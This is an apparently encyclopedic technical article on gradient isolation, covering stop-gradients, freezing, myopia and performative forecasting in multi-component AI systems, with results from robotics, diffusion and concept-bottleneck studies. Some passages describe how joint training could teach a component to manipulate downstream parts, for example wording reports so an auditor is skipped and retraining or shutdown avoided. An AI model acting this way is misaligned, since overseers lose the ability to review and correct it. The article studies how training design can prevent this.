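# Gradient isolation: training AI components that work together without rewarding them for each other's results

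## Why joint training can make a component far-sighted

Gradient isolation is the practice of training the parts of an AI system so that no part gets credit for what the other parts do with its output. The problem it addresses has grown as more systems consist of several trained parts. For example, one language model may search documents, a second may summarise the results, and a third may act on the summary. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the name compound AI systems for these and for what other researchers call multi-agent systems or language model pipelines. A *component* here means a separately identifiable trained part of such a system, with its own inputs and outputs. An *interface* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, as text, numbers or hidden states (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output).

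Take a system with two components. Component A reads a case file and writes a report. Component B reads the report and makes a decision. A is *upstream* of B, and B is *downstream* of A. The developers can score the report, perhaps for accuracy, and score the decision by how things turned out. The *system outcome* is the system's final result together with the score computed from it.

A component's behavior depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training needs a loss, which is a number that is high when the output is bad. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This is straightforward with one component and one loss, but with several components, someone has to decide which of them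 should change when the final result is poor. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". He traces it back to the 1970s, when John Holland began designing systems of small rules in which a rule that produced a good result passed part of its reward back to the rule that had activated it. Some rules accumulated reward by activating useful ones while contributing nothing themselves. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in today's neural networks, also passes credit back along chains, and Demski regards it as the correct version of what Holland was attempting.

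### The term that rewards steering

Write $\theta_A$ for A's weights, $a$ for the report, and $b(a)$ for the decision, which depends on the report. *Joint training*, also called end-to-end training, adjusts both components to lower the sum of the loss on the report and the loss on the decision:

$$L = L_A(a) + L_B(b(a))$$

A's weights affect this sum only through the report, but the report enters it twice. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the rates of change along each path and adds up the paths:

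$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_A} = \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_A} \;+\; \frac{\partial L_B}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_A}$$

The first term concerns A's own task. The second is *cross-component credit*, a training signal that changes one component because of what another did with the first one's output. Its factors, from right to left, measure how the report changes with A's weights, how the decision changes with the report, and how B's loss changes with the decision.

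The middle factor, $\partial b/\partial a$, measures how much each change to the report would change B's decision. Multiplied by the factor to its left, it shows which changes would lower B's loss, and training makes A more likely to write that way. This is often harmless, since a clearer report makes for a better decision. But the formula doesn't account for why a change works. Suppose B tends to postpone the decision whenever a report contains caveats, and postponed decisions score badly. The second term then pushes A to drop caveats, even true ones. If $L_A$ measures accuracy, the first term pushes A to keep the true ones. Training settles where the two pushes cancel, and the report there is generally less accurate than it could be. A small change to A's weights would still make it more accurate, but would raise $L_B$ by about as much as it lowered $L_A$.

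Even if A has no model of B, gradient descent can move it in small steps toward wording that lowers the joint loss. A capable A might also find such wording by predicting B's reaction, since a component that can do so will write reports with a lower joint loss.

If a component C acts on B's decision, A's gradient gains another term, for C's loss, and so on down the chain. Joint training can therefore make A far-sighted, because A's task ends with the report but its training signal includes the losses from every later scored step that the report affects. The same thing can happen inside a single language model. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) treats the computation at each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate step with its own loss. The full gradient then splits into terms that pair the weights used at one position with the loss at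 the same or a later position. The terms that involve later losses encourage "pre-caching", in which the model computes something of no use at the present token because it will help with a later one.

The second term belongs in the gradient if the developers care about the sum, and training without it optimises something other than what they want. The reason to remove it is what else A may learn when trained with it.

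### Credit crosses text interfaces too

When the interface carries text, the derivative $\partial b/\partial a$ does not exist, because words change in discrete steps. Even so, components that pass text are not isolated if they share a reward.

*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) built networks of language-model components that send each other written messages. It gave the components no roles such as planner or critic, and used REINFORCE to train them all on a single reward for a correct final answer. Each component samples a message, the system produces an answer, and each component's update is the final reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of its own message. Messages that came before correct answers become more likely. No gradient passes through the text, but the average of these updates is still the gradient of the expected final reward with respect to that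 component's weights, and that expected reward depends on how everything downstream reacts to the message. Developers have good reason to train this way, because the jointly trained networks did better than both collaborating models with fixed weights and other trained baselines on reasoning, domain-knowledge and coding tasks.

Shared rewards are common in this kind of work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that give every agent the same team reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a setup close to the report writer's, in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver produces the answer. The paper argues that shared rewards cannot identify which message helped, so an agent that contributed little, or did harm, receives the same signal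 as its partner. It instead compares the joint outcome with what would have happened without one agent's contribution. This makes credit more precise, but the Thinker's credit still depends on what the Solver does.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that in systems including chains such as planner, solver and critic, a shared reward gives each agent the correct gradient for the whole system. This gradient is noisy because each agent's update also reflects chance variation in the other agents' outputs. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise. Better credit assignment of this kind therefore still rewards steering, and may help a component learn it faster.

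### Following one channel and ignoring another

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) gives a general account of training that covers only some of a system's effects, which others had been calling "myopia" or "stop-gradients". Demski writes the loss as $l(w, w^*)$, where both arguments are the same weights, acting through two channels. Training optimizes through the first channel and treats the second as fixed. His game-theory example is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks the best strategy given what the others do, ignoring that the others know that strategy and have adapted to it. In the game of chicken, a driver known for going straight can win more often than such a player, because the others learn to swerve. Demski calls a system that uses every channel of influence a full agent, and one that leaves some unused a partial agent.

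Demski came to argue that ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on questions with known answers, produces partial agency by default, though he had tended to think engineers would have to impose it against resistance. Suppose a network's answer to one question could change the correct answer to the next and make it easier to predict. The manipulative answer does slightly worse on the first question and much better on the second, but training still doesn't favour it. The update after the second question strengthens the parts of the network that gave the good answer there, which aren't necessarily the parts that made the question easy. The parts that did the manipulating are only penalised for the first question, and parts that answer it straightforwardly gradually displace them. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it deliberately traces rewards back to earlier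 actions.

Demski called these ideas "very rough intuitions" and left open whether anyone could formalise them. He also named an exception for cases where training produces an inner optimiser, a structure within the network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The same structure can then both bear the loss from manipulation and receive the gain. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out another gap, and Demski agreed. A model might tamper with the *current* question, for instance by overwriting the stored answer that the training program compares with the model's.

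The main difficulty with the report writer, A, is that the default protection works only between training examples, and A's report and B's decision belong to the same example. Backpropagation carries gradients from the joint loss to A's weights through both channels. REINFORCE multiplies A's update by a reward that arrives after B has acted. Developers who want to train A through only one channel have to deliberately block the other.

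Rohin Shah had read Demski's argument as depending on the assumption that training examples are independent of one another. Demski at first accepted this, then concluded that he had conflated two ideas, which he separated in *IID vs Myopia*, the opening part of his post *Defining Myopia* (2019). An episode is a stretch of activity whose rewards depend on nothing outside it, such as a single game of chess. A learner in an episodic setting ignores what lies beyond the episode because it has nothing to gain there. *Myopic training* leaves later effects out of the training signal even where they exist. Demski expresses the difference with a function $f_n(i)$, the weight that reward $i$ should have in decision $n$. Under what he calls absolute myopia, only the decision's own reward has weight, while under episodic myopia every reward in the same episode does.

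If the report is decision 1 and B's choice is decision 2, both fall within one episode, so episodic training sets $f_1(2)$ to one, while isolation requires it to be zero. Splitting a long task into short episodes will not separate A from B as long as both work within each episode. Myopia in this sense doesn't restrict what a component may read, so B can use everything A wrote, and a myopic component can have a long memory.

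Demski also found that absolute myopia, as defined, permits a predictor to score well by choosing a forecast that will come true because it is published. The report writer, A, could do the same. Suppose $L_A$ checks A's forecasts against later events, and A forecasts that a project will fail. B reads the report and cancels the project, so the forecast comes true. $L_A$ therefore depends on B's decision, even though it looks local. A *local objective*, one intended to judge a component only on its own task, has to avoid this as well.

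### What short-sighted training does for correction

All of this describes the training signal. A component is *myopic* if it does not act for the sake of effects beyond the boundary, however its developers trained it. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the two, arguing that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. In its toy problem, pressing a button earns one point now and loses ten in the next episode. Myopic training counts only the one point, so it favours pressing. An agent could still refrain because its goal happens to be leaving the button alone, or because it reasons that its earlier selves think as it does and will spare it the penalty by refraining if it refrains too. A component can also have goals that come from outside the training signal. Demski had made a related point in *Partial Agency*, that a selection process indifferent to some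 channel need not produce agents indifferent to it.

Much of the interest in myopia comes from the problem of keeping AI systems open to human correction. Demski counts respecting an off button as partial agency, because the system leaves a channel of influence unused. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. They doubt that testing would reveal this in sufficiently capable agents, and propose barring developers from building them.

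Suppose B can send a case to a human auditor, who may find fault with A and have it retrained or switched off. Audits are slow and lower the system's score, so joint training gives A credit for wording that leads B to skip the audit. If A's training signal stops at the report, A gets no credit for that effect. In general, *training* gives a component that gets no reward for later events no reason to influence whether people oversee it, change it or shut it down. The button problem shows why this does not establish that the component will accept correction.

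In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) looked for a property that would be easy to train and verify and would make any well-performing model safe. When the discussion turned to myopia, Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would use up the world's resources in half a second if that served its goal in the next half. In favor of myopia, Hubinger described a model trained to imitate a person who can consult the model. A far-sighted imitator might answer with a blank string so that it had only the person to predict, which would make it useless. Demski's objection is a good one against horizons measured in time. Gradient isolation sets its boundary at the interface instead, which excludes B's decision however quickly it follows, but not any harm that $L_A$ itself rewards.

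Four designs aim to keep cross-component credit away from A:

- A *stop-gradient* at the interface passes the report to B unchanged and passes no gradient back.
- With separate training and *freezing*, developers finish A first and keep its weights unchanged while they train B.
- Under approval-based training, an overseer scores the report on its expected merits, without waiting to see what B's decision leads to.
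- Scoring with B held fixed either runs the report through a B whose weights cannot change, or computes the score as if B had decided as it would have on a baseline report, which is meant to remove A's *control incentive*, the prospect of a higher score from influencing B's decision.

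## Stopping gradients at the interface between components

A stop-gradient is a small change to the training code at the point where A's output enters B. Written as an operator, it has two properties:

$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{sg}(x)}{dx} = 0$$

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that no mathematical function can both return its input and have a slope of zero, since a function that returns its input has a slope of one. The stop-gradient operator is instead an instruction to the software that computes gradients. The documentation of JAX, a machine-learning library, illustrates it with the derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$, which is normally 6. With $x$ inside a stop-gradient, the square is still 9, but the computed derivative is 0.

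A single training step shows what this does to two components. Suppose A's report is one number, $a$, which A's only weight sets directly. The number should be 1 and is currently 1.2, and A's loss is $(a-1)^2$. B multiplies the report by its own weight $w$, currently 2, and should produce 4, so its loss is $(wa-4)^2$. B's output is 2.4, which is too low. In joint training the gradient for A is

$$2(a-1) + 2(wa-4)\,w = 0.4 - 6.4 = -6$$

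With a step size of 0.05, the report moves from 1.2 to 1.5, which is further from the truth but brings B closer to its target. If B instead computes $w\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$, the second term disappears, A's gradient is 0.4, and the report moves to 1.18. B's weight has the same gradient in both cases and rises from 2 to about 2.19, so B still learns to make the best use of whatever A writes.

B could remove all of its error here by raising $w$ to 4, so both joint training and training with the stop-gradient can end with an accurate report. The results differ when B can't compensate. If $w$ stayed at 2, joint training would take the report to 1.8, while training with the stop-gradient would still take it to 1.

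If A had no loss of its own, the stop-gradient would leave it with zero gradient, and its weights would never change. Developers who cut the gradient have to decide what A should learn from instead.

### Knowledge insulation in robot models

Some robotics developers already put a stop-gradient between two large components. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Its developers start with a backbone, which is a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. They add a smaller network, the action expert, which turns the backbone's internal states into smooth movements. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients can damage what the backbone has learned. When instructed to put a spoon in a bin, one such model, π0, picked up a piece of trash instead.

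Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, blocked those gradients and called the method knowledge insulation. In their model the two components meet only in the attention layers. In an attention layer, each position in the sequence forms a query, compares it with the keys of other positions, and takes in a mix of those positions' values, with more weight on the keys that match best. The expert's positions use their own queries $Q_a$ to look up keys $K_b$ and values $V_b$ that the backbone has computed. Driess and colleagues put a stop-gradient on both. The match between the expert's queries and the backbone's keys becomes

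$$Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top$$

and the expert takes in

$$P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights that the expert's positions place on the backbone's positions and on each other. The expert receives the same numbers as it would without the operator and can still learn what to look up, but its loss no longer affects any backbone weight. Both stop-gradients are necessary, because blocking only the keys would leave a path through the values.

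The backbone keeps its own loss, next-token prediction. It learns to predict text in general vision-language data and the robot's recorded movements, which a program has converted into discrete tokens. The expert learns the same movements as continuous values. Training mixes a recorded movement with random noise, and the expert learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. The discrete and continuous versions cannot attend to each other, so the model cannot predict one by reading the other. At run time only the expert produces movements, which is much faster than producing them token by token. Driess and colleagues consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions, because otherwise its internal states might not contain the information the expert needs. When they froze the backbone entirely, the robot scored 0%.

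π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. This doesn't measure the stop-gradient alone, because π0 also lacks the discrete movement tokens. The new model learned about as fast as π0-FAST, which uses those tokens and has no separate expert, so most of the speed probably comes from the tokens. Training on both versions of the movements adds about 20% to the computation per step, which the faster learning more than repays.

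A fairer comparison is with a version that keeps both losses and removes only the stop-gradient. When putting objects into a kitchen drawer in a setting absent from the training data, that version had trouble following instructions and did significantly worse. It cleared a table well when trained on a single type of robot, but completed less of the task when trained on many types. Adding web data also helped a model without the stop-gradient follow instructions, so web data and the stop-gradient partly substitute for each other. The real-world tests used ten attempts per task and model, enough to detect only large differences.

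The results on generalization are mixed. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model set records on two groups of tasks, at 98.0% and 96.0%, but reached only 85.8% on the group with the longest tasks, where another model scored 94.5%. The web data was particularly important when a mobile robot handled objects it had never encountered.

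In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) tested insulation both with and without subtask training, in which the model practises predicting the next subtask in words. They trained four versions of a two-armed robot's model, one for each combination of the two methods, and gave each version 150 attempts across six tasks. Insulation raised the success rate from 17.3% to 26.0% without subtask training, and from 24.7% to 28.0% with it. They estimated the standard error of each average at roughly 3 to 4 points, so the first difference is suggestive and the second could easily be chance. On the two tasks that were absent from the training data, insulation raised the success rate from 8% to 10% without subtask training, and from 12% to 24% with it, based on 50 attempts per figure.

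*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model for laboratory robots, instead places the stop-gradient at the backbone's final hidden states. The backbone runs once, and the expert receives a detached copy of those states. The backbone again trains on its token losses. The model succeeded in 71.1% of simulated laboratory tasks under familiar conditions and 70.0% under altered ones, while the next best model succeeded in about 63% under each. Ren and colleagues write that letting gradients from the expert's loss reach the backbone made its internal states less reliable. However, they don't report results for the final model without the stop-gradient, so it is unknown how much the stop-gradient contributed.

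All of these developers made this choice to get better robots, not for safety. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, likewise presents insulation as a remedy for lost knowledge and slow training. This work still shows that large models can train well with a gradient cut between components. It offers little evidence about steering, because every loss compares the model's output with recorded demonstrations, so neither component could lower its loss by changing what happens in the world. The evidence is also limited because the backbone's own loss covers nearly the same task as the expert's. Similarly, if a report writer, A, were trained to predict B's decisions as well as to write reports, A would learn a good deal about B even though no gradient came back from it.

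### When the diffusion loss reaches the encoder

Image generators show more directly what the blocked gradient can do. In a latent diffusion model, an encoder compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. Together they form an autoencoder. A diffusion model learns to generate new latents. Developers usually train the autoencoder first and freeze it.

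The diffusion model's training mixes a latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model receives $z_t$ and has to predict $\epsilon - z_0$. Since $z_0$ comes from the encoder, letting the gradient of the diffusion loss reach the encoder allows it to lower that loss by making latents easier to predict. In the extreme case, every image would have the same latent, $c$. The diffusion model could then calculate the noise exactly, as $(z_t - (1-t)c)/t$, and its loss would be zero, even though the latent would contain no information about the image. The encoder's own loss, which measures how well the decoder can reconstruct the image, discourages this.

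In *SpeeDiff*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder and a diffusion model together from scratch, with and without a stop-gradient between the diffusion loss and the encoder. The scores below are FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Each row adds an improvement to the setup in the row above.

| Training set-up | Diffusion loss blocked from encoder | Diffusion loss reaches encoder |
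|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| With added pixel loss | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| With improved architecture | 7.52 | 3.66 |
| With features aligned to a pretrained vision model | 3.47 | 1.69 |

In the basic version, letting the gradient through made the images far worse. The latents had collapsed into a few narrow clusters. The diffusion model could recover a clean latent almost perfectly from a noisy one, but the image decoded from it was still far from the original. The encoder had lowered the downstream loss by changing its output in a way that made it worse for its actual purpose, much as the report writer in the earlier example drops true caveats that lead B to postpone.

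Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the gradient and adding another loss. The diffusion model estimates the clean latent, the decoder turns the estimate into an image, and the new loss compares that image with the original. A latent that is easy to predict but carries no information now produces a high loss. With this loss, the results in the right-hand column are about twice as good as those on the left. So stopping the gradient was better only while the joint loss could be exploited, and afterwards it meant missing a large improvement.

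This is harder to repeat for a report writer. Zhang and colleagues could compare each image with the original pixel by pixel, which catches nearly any information the encoder throws away. A similar check on reports would need a measure of everything a report should convey, including points that B never uses.

A related design lets the gradient in gradually. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), the two components generate text instead of images, and the losses pull the latents in opposite directions. Larger latents are easier to decode, while smaller ones make the diffusion task trivial. The encoder learned poorly when both losses acted on it from the start. The solution was to train it on reconstruction first, then multiply the diffusion gradient by a factor $\gamma$ that rises from almost 0 to 1. Such a factor can be built from the stop-gradient itself, since

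$$\gamma x + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sg}(x)$$

has the value $x$ and the slope $\gamma$. Because the factor ends at 1, this postpones cross-component credit without removing it. A developer who wanted less steering at a lower cost could hold $\gamma$ somewhere in between, but A would then still gain something from every change that helps B.

### Leaving upstream tokens out of the objective

At an interface that carries text there is no derivative to stop. Credit gets back to A through the reward instead, as it did in the networks of language models that Lu and colleagues trained. Suppose A writes tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$, B reads them and writes tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the system then earns a reward $R$. Joint training with REINFORCE makes all of these tokens more likely in proportion to $R$:

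$$R\sum_i \nabla \log \pi_A(x_i) \;+\; R\sum_j \nabla \log \pi_B(y_j)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a component gave to the token it wrote, considering the text before it. The equivalent of a stop-gradient is to leave A's tokens out of the part that $R$ multiplies, and to give them a separate reward, $R_A$:

$$R_A\sum_i \nabla \log \pi_A(x_i) \;+\; R\sum_j \nabla \log \pi_B(y_j)$$

B still reads everything A wrote. Developers do this with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count toward a loss. Masks are routine in language model training, and the robot models above use them to select the tokens the backbone should learn to predict.

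Stopping gradients at the interface works if A and B have separate weights. If a single model serves as both, rewarding B's tokens also changes the weights that produce A's tokens, and gradients can flow from B's positions back to A's inside the network.

The subtask training in *FineART* comes close to this arrangement, although it uses imitation instead of rewards. The model first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces movements to carry it out. It learns to write subtasks only from labels that people wrote for recorded demonstrations, and it learns to produce movements from examples that already include those labels. Whether the robot succeeds doesn't affect how the model learns to phrase a subtask.

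This separation may have hurt performance in one test. Choghari and colleagues asked the robot to prepare breakfast, which takes several minutes. The training data included the individual steps but not the whole task. The model failed all 25 attempts when it wrote its own subtasks, but succeeded 76% of the time when a person supplied them. The person also judged when each step was complete, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the robot's movements were evidently good enough, and the weak point was the subtask text or its timing. Training on the outcome might have improved both, since it would have penalized subtasks that left the robot stuck.

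As with the cancelled project, a separate reward for A offers no protection if that reward depends on what B does, and a reward for accurate forecasts often does.

### Where stop-gradient training settles

Suppose A forecasts the probability $p$ that a project will fail. B reads the forecast and cuts the project's funding accordingly, and the project then fails with probability

$$q = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

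A's loss is the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the project fails and $p^2$ if it doesn't. On average this comes to

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the project is, and is largest when the probability of failure is 50%. A can therefore lower its loss either by forecasting more accurately or by pushing the project toward a more predictable outcome, whether failure or success.

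With a stop-gradient at the interface, B receives $\mathrm{sg}(p)$, so training treats $q$ as a constant. The gradient is $2(p-q)$, and descending it always moves the forecast toward the current probability of failure. With a step size of 0.25, each update moves the forecast half the distance. A forecast of 0.9 leads to a failure probability of 0.74, so the next forecast is 0.82. That leads to a failure probability of 0.692, so the next forecast is 0.756. The forecasts approach 0.5, where $q$ is also 0.5 and the gradient is zero. The expected loss there is 0.25.

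The full gradient has another term for the effect of the forecast on the project:

$$2(p-q) + 0.6\,(1-2p)$$

At $p = 0.6$ the failure probability is 0.56, so the forecast should be lower to be accurate. The first term of the gradient is 0.08, which would lower the forecast, but the second is −0.12, so training raises it. Substituting for $q$ in the expected loss gives $0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2$, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 at 0 and 1, so training with the full gradient drives the forecast to 0 or 1. At 1 the forecaster predicts certain failure for a project that fails 80% of the time, yet it has a lower loss than the accurate forecaster at 0.5.

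Oesterheld and colleagues studied this problem for proper scoring rules in general. Under these rules, which include squared error, an honest forecast scores best as long as forecasts can't affect the outcome. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, as 0.5 is here. With a stop-gradient, the gradient is zero at every fixed point and, for well-behaved scoring rules, nowhere else. Without the stop-gradient, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

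A better scoring rule can't replace the stop-gradient in most cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. However, these rules penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than the same errors at others, which would make them hard to train with. For three or more outcomes, no rule can achieve this closeness.

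The way training estimates the gradient also matters, even with the same loss. Suppose A issues a forecast, and the training program records whether the project failed and differentiates the squared error against that record. The program treats the record as a number with no link back to the forecast, so this is stop-gradient training without a special operator. If A instead samples its forecasts from a range and a policy gradient reinforces those that scored well, training favors forecasts near 0 and 1 because they have the lowest average loss. Switching a forecaster from supervised learning to reinforcement learning would therefore bring the incentive back, even if the score stayed the same.

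The same applies to the masked objective for text. If $R_A$ rewards accurate forecasts, REINFORCE gives A's tokens credit for making the forecast come true, even though the mask keeps $R$ away from them. For scores that can't be differentiated, Oesterheld and colleagues mention a way around this called decoupled approval. Training samples one output to take effect and independently samples another to score, so the forecast that earns the score isn't the one that influenced the project.

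### Influence without an incentive

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, give two reasons for preferring forecasters trained this way. Their forecasts are honest, so people can base decisions on them. Their training also doesn't favor fixed points that score well, whereas a forecaster that maximizes its score prefers outcomes that are easy to predict. Treutlein and Hudson describe fixed points as the Nash equilibria of a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other chooses the resulting probability, each taking the other's choice as given. Demski had used the Nash equilibrium in *Partial Agency* as his model of optimizing through only one channel.

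But which fixed point the forecaster reaches can still matter a great deal. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, stop-gradient training moves the forecast away from 60%, to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest, but the network's initialization affects how likely the bank is to suffer a run.

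The convergence result of Oesterheld and colleagues holds only near a fixed point and only if the forecast's influence is weak enough. For squared error this means that a change in the forecast must produce a smaller change in the probability. The project example satisfies the condition, since raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by six. Suppose instead that B reacts more strongly, so that

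$$q = 1.2p - 0.1$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. A forecast of 0.5 is still a fixed point, but it is no longer stable. If chance moves the forecast to 0.51, the probability of failure becomes 0.512, and training raises the forecast to follow it. Each half-step makes the distance from 0.5 a tenth larger. After about forty steps the forecast has passed 0.9, the probability soon reaches its limit of 1, and the forecast follows it there. A small error in the other direction would have made the project certain to succeed.

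The full gradient leads to the same extremes, and near 0.5 it is seven times as strong as the stopped gradient. The stop-gradient slows the drift and removes any reward for causing it, but the project still ends up just as far from where it began. Each step moves the forecast toward the true probability at that moment, but the probability keeps moving further ahead, so the error grows to about eight percentage points. It falls to zero only after the probability reaches its limit. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider forecasters safest when they predict only things they cannot influence.

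The strength of the influence depends on B, and the stop-gradient does not limit B's training. As A's forecasts become more accurate, B benefits more from relying on them. The system can then move from the stable case to the unstable one while A's training objective stays the same.

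## Training components separately and freezing them

A stop-gradient blocks credit between components A and B while they train together. Developers can also block it by training A first and freezing its weights before they start on B. B then produces no loss while A is training, and its later loss can't change A's frozen weights.

The developers first train the report writer, A, on a local objective. For example, people might check each report against its case file and mark the errors, without knowing what anyone will decide based on the report. An overseer's approval can also serve as the objective. When A stops improving, the developers freeze it, run it on many case files, and train B on the resulting reports. They then test the assembled system.

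The developers also need a rule for retraining, since they can unfreeze A at any time. A stays isolated if they retrain it only when its local score drops, for example because a new kind of case file has come in, and only on the same local objective. If they retrain A whenever B makes bad decisions, the system's outcome influences A's training again, through the developers' choices. Retraining also changes the reports A writes, so B, which learned to read the old ones, may need retraining too.

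### One model, three ways to train it

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), an older paper, compares separate and joint training on the same architecture, which avoids the problem of comparing systems that also differ in other ways. A concept bottleneck model interprets an image in two steps. The first component (A) estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. The second (B) uses only those estimates to predict the final answer, such as how severe the arthritis is. The training data contain experts' labels for the concepts as well as the correct final answers.

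Write $A(x)$ for the estimates from image $x$, $c$ for the experts' labels, and $y$ for the correct answer. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes:

- *Independent training* gives B ideal inputs. A minimizes $L_A(A(x), c)$ and B minimizes $L_B(B(c), y)$, so B doesn't encounter A's output until the developers assemble the system.
- *Sequential training* gives B real inputs. A trains in the same way, the developers freeze it, and B then minimizes $L_B(B(A(x)), y)$.
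- *Joint training* adjusts both components to minimize $\lambda L_A(A(x), c) + L_B(B(A(x)), y)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

Both of the separate regimes isolate A. With independent training, B isn't exposed to A's mistakes, whereas with sequential training it can learn to allow for them. But an independently trained B isn't tied to a particular A, so the developers can swap in a more accurate A without retraining B.

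The experiment used about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten concepts each, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing color. The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The last row shows a standard model trained only on the final answer.

| Training | X-rays: severity error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
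| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

On the x-rays, the sequential model, which isolates A, performed as well as the joint one, and it needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. On the birds, joint training reduced error by about four percentage points. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model was free to modify the concepts to help with the final task. The joint model's attribute error was if anything slightly lower, so a developer who checked only A's local score wouldn't have noticed that A had also been trained to help B.

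The difference appeared when they simulated an expert correcting A's estimates while the system was in use. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, because its B had learned from correct values. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the concepts little weight, got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its B had learned to rely on numbers that no longer represented the concepts they were named for.

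Joint training also lost its advantage on unfamiliar images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, the joint and independent models each misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential model misidentified 49.6%.

Like the robot experiments, these can't show whether A would manipulate B, because the correct answers are fixed in advance. They measure how much the system gains when A is allowed to change what it passes on. The bird data also favor separate training, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A correct list of attributes is therefore almost enough to identify the species, while few reports would give a decision maker such complete information.

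### Information that the labels don't contain

Researchers call it leakage when the numbers that A passes to B contain information that isn't in the concept labels. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. Joint training can teach A to encode this information in the exact value it gives for the grade. A doctor then can't see what the recommendation is based on, and correcting the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

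*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced leakage to joint training, which rewards A for passing on anything that helps B, and suggested training A without reference to the final task. But in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found leakage under sequential training too. They trained A to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. They then froze A and trained B to tell odd digits from even ones using A's two estimates. The labels were useless for this, so B should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

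A's estimates are probabilities that depend on how far an image lies from the boundary A has drawn between 4s and everything else. A 9 might get a higher probability than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. B can learn which probabilities tend to go with odd digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, with A projecting the images onto a few dimensions that preserve some of the original data's structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, carried much of this structure, and that leakage grew with the number of concepts.

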